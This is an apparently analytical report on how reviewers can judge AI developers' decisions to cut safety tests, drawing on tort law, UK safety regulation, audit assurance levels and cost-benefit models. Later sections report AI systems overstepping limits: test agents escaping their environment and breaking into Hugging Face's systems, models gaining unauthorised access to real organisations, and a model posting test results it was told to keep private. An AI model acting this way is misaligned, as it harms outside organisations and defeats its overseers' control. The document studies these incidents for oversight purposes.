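The example developer might argue that its rival's launch forced it to decide quickly. The law on sudden emergencies is a useful comparison, because it sometimes excuses decisions that would be careless in calmer circumstances.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (2025) is a standard instruction for juries in negligence cases. To rely on an emergency, a person must prove that:

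- a sudden and unexpected situation put someone in actual or apparent danger of immediate injury;
- they did not cause it; and
- they acted as a reasonably careful person would have done in similar circumstances, even if another course later looks safer.

A rival's launch does not meet the first requirement, because losing customers is not an injury of this kind. Competing launches are also predictable in the AI industry. In 2011 New York's highest court considered a driver who was heading west in the late afternoon and blamed the sun's glare for an accident. The court held that the glare was foreseeable and therefore not an emergency, according to LexPlug's *Lifson v. City of Syracuse*.

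New York's rule protects people who face a sudden circumstance "not of their own making" with little or no time to think, as quoted by the New York Appellate Digest (2013). The developer in the example did not cause its rival's launch, but chose to match it. It had time to think, and could have kept to its six-week plan and lost some business.

Releasing a new model after ten days of testing might be the careful choice in a real emergency, such as when criminals are using a flaw in the developer's current model to attack hospitals and only the new model fixes it. Under California law, the danger need only be apparent, so the developer could still rely on the emergency if it reasonably but wrongly believed that the hospitals were at risk.

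Even then, a reviewer should ask how the emergency arose. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law quoted in Dog Bite Law's *Sudden Emergency Doctrine*, a person who responds well to an emergency can still be liable for the conduct that produced it. If the developer had ignored reports of the flaw for three months, that neglect would be unreasonable even if the quick release was reasonable.

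The comparison isn't exact, since most of these cases involve drivers with seconds to react. A developer with ten days has much less excuse for a poor decision. If it created the urgency itself by setting a tight launch date, that can explain why it cut a test but should not lower the standard it has to meet.

### How confident a review can be

A strict review can still be unreliable, because a reviewer could apply fresh judgment after reading only a single press release. The reviewer should therefore state which standard it used and how much it could verify.

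Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for describing how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; differences between paperwork and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
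| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's workings; test logs, decision records and staff from several teams | Problems outside the areas the auditor sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

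In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

In an AAL-1 audit of the example release, the auditor could report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the model could reliably help novices, but would have to take most of the developer's statements on trust. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could repeat a sample of the 60 runs, read the release records and interview the testing team. The auditor might discover that staff had left successful runs out of the count, but could still miss a carefully forged log. A reviewer therefore needs roughly AAL-2 to say that the developer followed a sound process, and not just that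 its documents describe one.

The confidence an audit provides can also be short-lived. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the model, its filters or the tools it can use may make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so an audit should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

The levels reflect an auditor's access and effort, not a measured error rate. An AAL-2 conclusion should deserve more trust than an AAL-1 conclusion about the same question, but readers can't convert either level into a probability that the conclusion is correct.

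### Scoring against outside criteria

Graded scoring can show how far short a developer fell, which a pass-or-fail result mostly cannot. It also lets a reviewer use criteria that the developer did not write.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Its researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework received 0% if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if it was exemplary, with other grades in between. A firm promise scored higher than one that left the company free to decide later. One researcher made the first assessment of each criterion, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers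 then combined the scores into four equally weighted areas:

| Area | Median | Highest developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary developer that adopts the best existing practice on every criterion. It helps reviewers judge what a careful developer could do, because each part of it has already been promised by at least one company. A developer with an average framework can say that it matches its competitors, but not that doing better is impossible.

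OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Small differences in rank mean little. Another group, AI Lab Watch, looked at a broader range of safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

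These scores measure companies' written promises, not whether or how well they kept them. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card (a report describing a model and its tests). Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

A reviewer could score a single release in the same way, but should be careful with averages. Suppose the example developer gets 75% for its decision memo, 50% for its automated runs, 90% for being able to withdraw the model and 0% for testing with novices. With equal weights, it scores 54%. If the novice trial counts for half and the other three share the rest equally, it scores 36%. Both averages partly hide the zero, which is the most important finding. The reviewer should publish the separate scores and set a minimum for any test that has no substitute, so that a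 well-written memo can't make up for a missing human trial.

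## Weighing a missing test against its cost

The example developer saved 32 days by cutting its tests. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the missing tests could have changed. The value of information is how much a test result improves the expected outcome because someone can act on it, so a result that nobody would act on has no value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally.

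### What the missing tests were worth

The calculation treats the missing 240 runs and the human trial as a single test. Its figures are invented:

- On day 10, there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous.
- If it is dangerous and the developer releases it as it stands, the expected loss is $10 billion.
- Extra safeguards would cost $1 billion and remove that loss.
- The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

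Without the test, releasing the model as it stands has an expected cost of $500 million (5% of $10 billion). Adding the safeguards costs $1 billion, so releasing the model without them is cheaper.

To see what the test adds, imagine 1,000 models like this one.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged models, 40 (about 30%) are dangerous. Releasing a flagged model without the safeguards would therefore cost about $3 billion on average, so the developer should add them. Only 10 of the 865 cleared models (about 1.2%) are dangerous. Releasing a cleared model without the safeguards would cost about $116 million on average, so the safeguards aren't worth adding.

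With the test, the developer pays for safeguards 13.5% of the time, which adds $135 million to the expected cost. It still releases a dangerous model 1% of the time, which adds another $100 million. The test therefore lowers the expected cost from $500 million to $235 million, so it is worth $265 million.

The developer should run the test if each day of delay costs less than about $8.3 million. The 32-day delay would cost $160 million at $5 million a day, which is worth it, and $320 million at $10 million a day, which isn't.

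A perfect test would be worth $450 million, because the developer would then pay for safeguards only for the 5% of models that needed them. If the delay really costs more than that, no test could justify it on these figures, and the reviewer doesn't need to argue about how good the test was.

The assumption that the test catches 80% of dangerous models is one of the shakiest. Bengio and colleagues describe current assessments of model capabilities as unreliable. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, its value would fall to $130 million, less than the cost of even the cheaper delay. A developer could use this to argue for skipping a weak test, but it also supports spending more on elicitation, because raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% would be worth $135 million.

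### Why the developer may see no value in the test

These figures include everyone's losses. If the developer bore only a tenth of the damage, or $1 billion, it would still have to pay the full cost of the safeguards.

Releasing a flagged model without safeguards would then cost the developer an expected $296 million (about 30% of $1 billion), while adding the safeguards would cost $1 billion. The developer would therefore release the model without safeguards whether the test flagged it or cleared it. Because no result would change that choice, the test would be worthless to the developer even if it were free and took no time.

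A flag could change the developer's decision only if the developer bore at least about 34% of the loss. If it bore half, the test would be worth $65 million to it, still too little to justify either delay. A developer can therefore truthfully tell a reviewer that it analysed the test and found no reason to run it, so the reviewer should ask whose losses the analysis included.

The test can also be worthless to society. If the chance that a model is dangerous is 1% before testing, a flag raises it to only 7.5%. The expected loss from releasing a flagged model is then about $750 million, which is less than the cost of the safeguards. Even a decision-maker who cared about everyone equally would therefore ignore the flag.

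But this result is sensitive to the size of the possible loss. At the same 1%, the test becomes useful again if the loss is above $13.4 billion instead of $10 billion, and at $50 billion the test is worth about $290 million. The calculation also counts only one decision, but results from a full set of tests can help the developer judge its next model, and published results can help other developers.

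### When nobody knows the probability

Before seeing a test result, two well-informed people could reasonably put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 2% and 20%. Such an estimate is called a prior. Even without knowing which estimate is right, a reviewer can work out how the case for running the test changes with the prior.

| Prior chance of danger | Best choice without the test | Value of the test | Net value if delay costs $160 million | Net value if delay costs $320 million |
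|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release as it stands | $0 | −$160 million | −$320 million |
| 3% | Release as it stands | $119 million | −$41 million | −$201 million |
| 5% | Release as it stands | $265 million | $105 million | −$55 million |
| 10% | Either | $630 million | $470 million | $310 million |
| 20% | Add safeguards | $360 million | $200 million | $40 million |
| 40% | Add safeguards | $0 | −$160 million | −$320 million |

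The test is most valuable at 10%, where the decision is closest. Above 10%, the developer should add the safeguards unless the model passes the test, and at 40% it should add them even if the model passes.

The reviewer does not need to settle on a single prior. At the lower cost of delay, the test is worth running for any prior between about 3.6% and 27%, and at the higher cost, for any prior between about 5.8% and 21%. People who disagree about the prior may still agree that it falls within the range. If they put it at 5%, the decision depends on the cost of delay, which is much easier to investigate than the prior.

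Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks companies to vary their assumptions in much the same way, especially if they want to show that a further precaution isn't reasonable. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis says companies often lack figures such as the frequency of accidents and the number of possible deaths. A developer that presents a single number without showing how much its conclusion depends on that number has not done enough.

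The developer's original plan also suggests how likely it thought danger was. Before its rival's launch, it intended to spend the extra 32 days. Assuming it put the cost of delay at $5 million a day and counted everyone's losses, that plan made sense only if it thought the chance of danger was at least 3.6%. The launch may have made delay more expensive, but it didn't make the model safer. The developer could cite the 60 failures to justify lowering its estimate, but they are weak evidence about the model's ability to teach a novice.

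The reviewer can also ask several specialists to estimate the danger separately, before any of them sees the developer's estimate. The result will be a rough range, but the lack of an agreed number doesn't justify treating the danger as zero. A company effectively does this when it calculates the price of a delay and leaves out the danger.

### Three rules for costly precautions

Judges and regulators had to weigh precautions against their costs long before anyone tested AI models. A reviewer can borrow three of their rules, which lead to different conclusions from the same figures.

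The best-known case is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat.

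Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He counted the attendant's loss of freedom as part of the burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made it bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

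In the example release, the reviewer should compare the cost of each delay with the net benefit of the missing tests, which would have been $265 million. The developer should therefore have accepted the $160 million delay but not the $320 million one. Comparing the delays with P times L, which is $500 million, would make the developer seem at fault in both cases. But the tests would not have removed that whole loss, because they would have missed some dangerous models and led to spending on safeguards. L covers injuries to other people too, so the full loss counts even if the developer would bear only a tenth of it.

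The British rule is stricter. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that the owner could leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its guidance for inspectors, interprets this as a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk.

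HSE has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb, under which costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. In the example, the more expensive delay costs about 1.2 times what the tests are worth. That is below the lowest of these limits, so the developer should have waited.

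The British rule might even require the safeguards without any test. They cost $1 billion, twice the $500 million expected loss they remove, and the rule's limit is 10 times. A reviewer who applied that limit would expect the developer to add the safeguards before release. The tests would then only help the developer decide whether to remove them later.

In a 2011 case, the UK's highest court criticised the test of gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The safety magazine SHP attributes the remark to Lord Mance. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reports that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation has recommended asking instead what is proportionate. Nail's law firm had proposed essentially the same test to the taskforce.

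The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. It argues that excessive caution has led to costly upgrades with no benefit to health. Regulators' guidance, for example, aims to keep the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts, although the average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The reforms are running late, with some clarifications of how to define risk more than 90 days overdue by the end of September, according to Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

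The government's complaint is strongest for small doses that scientists can measure. The danger from a frontier model could be huge and is very hard to measure, and HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. It sees the bias towards safety as partly compensating for imprecise estimates. Still, a high limit can justify almost any spending on safeguards. With a limit of 10, the developer would have to spend $1 billion on safeguards even if the chance of danger were 2% and the safeguards prevented an expected loss of only $200 million. A reviewer who uses this rule should state the limit and defend it.

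The third rule, 40 CFR 1502.22, dealt directly with missing information. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their major projects, and the rule covered gaps in those assessments. As the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) explained when it amended the rule, an agency had to obtain missing information about significant harm if the information was essential for a reasoned choice between alternatives and the overall cost of obtaining it was not exorbitant.

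If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to:

- disclose that the information was missing;
- explain why it mattered;
- summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist; and
- evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted methods.

Agencies also had to consider low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. An earlier version of the rule had required a "worst case analysis" from agencies that went ahead despite the uncertainty. The Council dropped that requirement in 1986 and ruled out analysis based on "pure conjecture".

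The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the repeal of all the Council's regulations under the Act, including this rule. The Act remains, and each agency now writes its own procedures, according to ENR's *Council on Environmental Quality Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (2026).

A reviewer can still use the idea. The human trial was essential to a reasoned choice because its result could have decided whether the developer added safeguards. It is harder to say whether $160 million or $320 million is exorbitant. "Exorbitant" suggests a ceiling on the cost itself, which a reviewer can apply without a prior, but people could argue indefinitely about where the ceiling should be.

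| Rule | If the delay costs $160 million | If the delay costs $320 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula, applied to the $265 million | Run the tests | Release without them |
| Gross disproportion, with a limit of 2 | Run the tests | Run the tests |
| Former US environmental rule | Run the tests, or disclose the gap if the cost is exorbitant | Run the tests, or disclose the gap if the cost is exorbitant |

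For dangers as serious as biological weapons, a reviewer should combine the British rule with the American duty of disclosure. The British rule's bias towards safety suits cases where the possible harm is enormous and the figures are poor. Disclosure is useful whatever the decision, because it takes almost no effort and lets other people check the reasoning. The example developer would have to publish that no novices had tried the model, explain that no other test covered this, report its 60 failures with the 4.9% upper bound, and estimate the danger by a method that specialists accept. However, a duty to disclose would, on its own, let the developer release the model as soon as it had described what it didn't know.

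### When staff, chips or time are short

Developers often blame a missing test on a shortage of people or chips. The reviewer should find out whether money could have solved the problem in time. If only a dozen people in the country can run a certain biological trial and all of them are busy, the shortage is real, and the developer can only wait or release the model without the trial. If the developer had no chips for the test because it was using them to train its next model, it made a budget choice, which the reviewer should judge like any other. To tell which happened, the reviewer can ask how the developer used its testing team and chips during the 32 days.

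Under the British rule, being unable to afford a safety measure doesn't excuse a company from taking it. HSE tells inspectors to ignore a company's size and finances, so that every company faces the same standard. Otherwise the companies with the least money could impose the greatest risks on other people. A small AI developer that can't afford to test a dangerous model could still release it in a more limited form or find a partner to pay for the tests.

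HSE counts the cost of shutting down a workplace to install a precaution, but expects companies to keep this cost as low as possible, for instance by doing the work during planned maintenance. AI developers can also shorten delays by planning ahead. If the example developer had recruited volunteers early and run the trial while other staff prepared the launch, it might have cut the delay from 32 days to 20. At $10 million a day, the delay would then have cost $200 million, and the tests would have been worth running even under the Hand formula. Before accepting the cost of a delay, a reviewer should therefore ask how much of it came from poor planning.

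When a shortage is real, the developer has to choose between dangers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes ranking efforts to reduce risk, so that an organisation can decide where to put its resources, among the uses of risk management. The best ranking depends on value for the effort spent. Suppose a developer has 30 days of a specialist's time left:

| Test | Specialist's time | Value |
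|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 30 days | $265 million |
| Sabotage | 20 days | $200 million |
| Cyberattacks | 10 days | $150 million |

If the tests' values are independent, the developer should run the sabotage and cyber tests, worth $350 million together, and leave out the biological test, even though it is the most valuable single test. That would justify an omission that looks alarming. But the reviewer should also ask why the developer had only one specialist. Even at $5,000 a day, another 30 days of work would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the biological test's value.

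Spreading effort evenly across dangers can waste all of it, even though it may feel fair. If hurried work reduced the biological test's catch rate to 20%, with the same rate of false alarms, a flag would raise the chance of danger from 5% to only 9.5%. That is too low to justify the safeguards, so the test would be useless. Five tests of this quality would not change any decisions. The developer would do better to run two of them properly and say openly that it skipped the other three.

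A company may also lack the capacity to act on what it finds. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one company's AI system for five months. Evaluators had new findings every fortnight, but the company updated the live system only three times. The study concludes that the company was probably limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, although a policy of bundling changes together would have produced the same pattern. A developer that can't fix the problems it already knows about would gain little from one more test, but it has a reason to release models more slowly.

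Delay also has downsides for people outside the company. The UK government argues, for example, that slow approvals for nuclear power prolong dependence on fossil fuels. A better AI model might help doctors, programmers, or security teams trying to find flaws before criminals do.

A reviewer should separate these costs from the developer's own lost sales. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million a day is profit that goes to a rival with an equally good model, and the other $4 million is lost benefit to users. The rival's gain cancels the developer's loss, so the delay costs society only $128 million, and the tests are worth the delay. The developer will see it differently because it loses the full $10 million a day.

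The benefit to defenders can be large enough to reverse this. If a model would let hospitals prevent $20 million of damage a day, 32 days without it would cost $640 million, more than even a perfect test is worth. But the developer could give the model to vetted hospital security teams and continue testing before giving anyone else access. The cost of delaying public release would then be much smaller. Attackers could also use a publicly released model, so the reviewer should count the extra damage they might do as well as the damage defenders might prevent.

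### Assuming the danger and adding safeguards

A developer that can't finish a test can act as if the model had failed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before, without having determined that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor in important tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the stricter level.

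The protections against misuse were mainly classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. To prevent theft of the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. It also said that acting early gave it time to improve the protections before they became essential.

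Assuming a model is dangerous without testing it makes sense when safeguards are cheap. In the example, safeguards cost $1 billion, which is too much at a 5% chance of danger if the reviewer only compares expected costs. If they cost less than $116 million, the expected loss from releasing a cleared model, the developer should add them even after a clear result. The test would then be worth nothing, so skipping it would be right.

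However, this assumes that the safeguards remove the whole loss, which real ones do not. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 misuse protections to stop people from extracting long chains of dangerous information, not to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and it expected people to discover new jailbreaks. If the example developer's safeguards failed 30% of the time, an expected loss of $150 million would remain. The developer would also need to test the safeguards to find out how often they failed, so it should use some of the time it saved for that.

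The developer also has to show that the danger is no worse than the one it has assumed. When Anthropic adopted ASL-3, it also ruled out the need for the next level up. A developer that skips its tests altogether can't show this, because it doesn't know whether the model is slightly above the threshold or far beyond it. In the example release, the developer might guard against a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon while releasing one that helps experts design a new weapon.

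Treating a model as dangerous out of caution restricts a developer more at higher risk levels, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. OpenAI could treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, add safeguards and still release it. Treating a model as Critical, the level GPT-6 Astra reached, can also mean halting its development. Developers therefore have far less incentive to assume Critical than High, so reviewers should expect stronger test evidence for a claim that a model falls short of Critical.

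Safeguards must also match the danger. A classifier that blocks questions about viruses doesn't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code, and restricting customers' access doesn't reduce the risk from internal deployment. The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this kind of mismatch.

The safeguards burden legitimate users too. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests, and a biologist whose work they interrupt every day may move to a less careful competitor. The safeguards also moderately increase the computing cost of each answer. A developer that finds these burdens too great has a good reason to run the missing test, since a convincing result could let it remove unnecessary safeguards.

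A precautionary label can also confuse outsiders. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, could not see how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The distinction matters when the company wants to relax the safeguards. If it wrote down in advance what evidence would justify relaxing them, a reviewer can check whether it has that evidence. Otherwise, a company could call safeguards precautionary and then drop them when they became inconvenient.

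The example developer could have blocked detailed questions about dangerous viruses and toxins from day 10 until the human trial was complete. If it had tested the block and found it held up well, that would have been a much better answer to the testing team than pointing out that it could withdraw the model. The developer would still have had to run the trial to learn whether the block was strong enough and to decide when to lift it.

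## Judging steps that cannot be undone, and tests put off until later

The example developer refused its testing team more time partly because it could withdraw a hosted model. Whether the human trial could safely wait until day 90 depends on how much withdrawing the model would undo.

### What a developer can take back

| Step | What the developer can do later | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
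| Hosted access | Restrict the model or switch it off | Answers that users have already copied |
| Wide integration into other companies' products | Switch it off, at a high cost to everyone who relies on it | Work those products have already done |
| Internal deployment | Stop staff and agents from using the model | Code and research the model has already produced |
| Published weights | Stop offering the download | Every copy already made |
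| Stolen weights | Secure its own systems | The thief's copy |
| Dangerous knowledge passed on | Warn the authorities | What the user has learned |

Hosted models are sometimes withdrawn. In 2026 the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by the former White House staffer Dean Ball. But withdrawal gets harder as customers build on a model. If a hospital books its appointments through the model, switching it off 90 days after release hurts patients who would not have noticed on the first day. A reviewer should therefore ask who a withdrawal would hurt at the time the developer might need to make it.

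Internal deployment can also do damage that remains after the model is switched off. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model could skew the results of its developer's experiments or steer researchers towards dead ends. The developer could then spend months looking for the damage.

A safety case for one form of release may not support another. If the case for a hosted service relies on the developer being able to withdraw it, that case does not support publishing the weights, which cannot be recalled.

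### The value of keeping options open

Being able to act on what you learn later has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the idea in 1974 in work on choices such as whether to develop a natural area, where building now rules out preserving it later.

Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it also does harm of 60 in each period it is in use, so the expected harm is 6 a period. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful.

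| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 |
| Wait, then release only if harmless | 0 | 90% of 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Offer a hosted service, then withdraw it if harmful | 10 − 6 = 4 | 90% of 10 = 9 | 13 |

Waiting is worth 9 and publishing now is worth 8, because a developer that waits can decide after it knows the answer. Without that learning, waiting would only mean publishing one period late, which is worth 4, and publishing now would be better. The difference of 5 between the two values of waiting is the option value. A hosted service keeps the same option and also provides the first period's net benefit.

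If the possible harm in the first period is *H*, hosting is worth 10 − 0.1*H* + 9 and waiting is still worth 9, so waiting is better once *H* exceeds 100. At *H* = 200, hosting is worth −1. Being able to withdraw a model does little good if the worst damage could happen before anyone withdraws it.

Being able to switch a model off also does little good if nobody notices the harm. Let *d* be the chance that the developer detects a harmful model in time to withdraw it for the second period. With the original harm of 60, hosting is worth 8 + 5*d*. If *d* is zero, hosting is worth 8, the same as publishing the weights.

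The same applies to waiting. If a delay has a chance *w* of revealing that the model is harmful, waiting is worth 4 + 5*w*, which beats publishing only when *w* is above 80%. Holding a model back for a month without testing it is mostly a waste of time.

### Learning by waiting and learning by release

Economists who model the release of AI disagree partly because they assume different ways of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, where information arrives with time alone, from learning by doing, where it comes from wider use of the technology. They classify Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model as learning by waiting, and the models by Joshua Gans (2025) and by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2023) as learning by doing.

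Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should generally adopt a risky new technology gradually, but Gans finds that faster adoption can be better when regulators learn from real use, especially if adoption can be reversed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that mandatory testing is not enough by itself, but comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap and developers are also liable for harm.

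To choose between these models, a reviewer has to ask how a particular danger would be discovered. A trial with novices can show before release whether they get further with an AI model's help, but an unusual way around the model's safeguards may be found only once a great many people are using it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning, and for a developer that gains more from success, or loses less from failure, than society does. They show that a cap on how widely the technology can spread by each date, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Because the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, society has no reason to push it to go faster if it chooses to stay below the cap. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) found that without hard limits the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, because the developer may know more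 than the regulator and has little incentive to report it truthfully.

For the example release, such a cap might be 1,000 vetted customers until the human trial is complete, and more after a good result. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can't determine the number, which they leave to democratic debate. They also assume that use of a technology never shrinks once it has spread, which makes early release of a hosted service look somewhat worse than it is.

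### When waiting is irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. For example, a patient whom a model could have helped may die while its release is delayed a month for testing.

Ball argues that developers earn back much of a model's enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay uses up some of that time. He also argues that developers need data from large-scale use to work out good safeguards. He thinks bad outcomes become more likely if only a few powerful organisations have the best models. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he presented the views as his own.

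The two-period example can illustrate his argument about timing. Suppose the total benefit is still 20, but 16 of it comes in the first period and 4 in the second. Publishing the weights is still worth 8, while the value of waiting falls from 9 to 3.6 (90% of 4), which is a good reason not to wait. But a hosted service is now worth 13.6, still more than publishing. His argument therefore supports early release in a form the developer can withdraw.

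OpenAI's experience supports Ball's point about learning from use, though on a much smaller scale than he had in mind. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks was enough to expose failures its tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

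According to Transformer, however, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. Leaking test results is fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not take them back, just as it could not take back leaked model weights.

### Harm before release

Both the economists' models and the example release treat release as the start of the danger. The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that danger can start before release. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public had no access to the models involved, which were a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and an even more capable unreleased model.

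METR's August investigation counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

There had been earlier signs. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the company ignored them to meet release deadlines.

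After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It did this partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. The stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

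Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. So the problem was not limited to one company's engineers.

A test can therefore have effects that nobody can undo, so asking for more tests is not always the cautious choice. If a test gives a model tools and a reason to attack something, a reviewer should ask what else the model could reach and who was monitoring it. An insecure test environment is a much better reason to postpone such a test than a rival's launch, as long as the developer also holds back the uses of the model that the test was meant to inform.

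### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that part of the safety decision should come before release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star" because the methods for AI are less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power.

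The documents would cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure for approving them:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
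- If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the developer starts a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it.

This deals with several weaknesses that earlier reviews of release decisions exposed. The dissent reaches the person who decides, and the developer has to show that continuing is safe. Because the pause is automatic, a run can't continue just because busy staff failed to answer.

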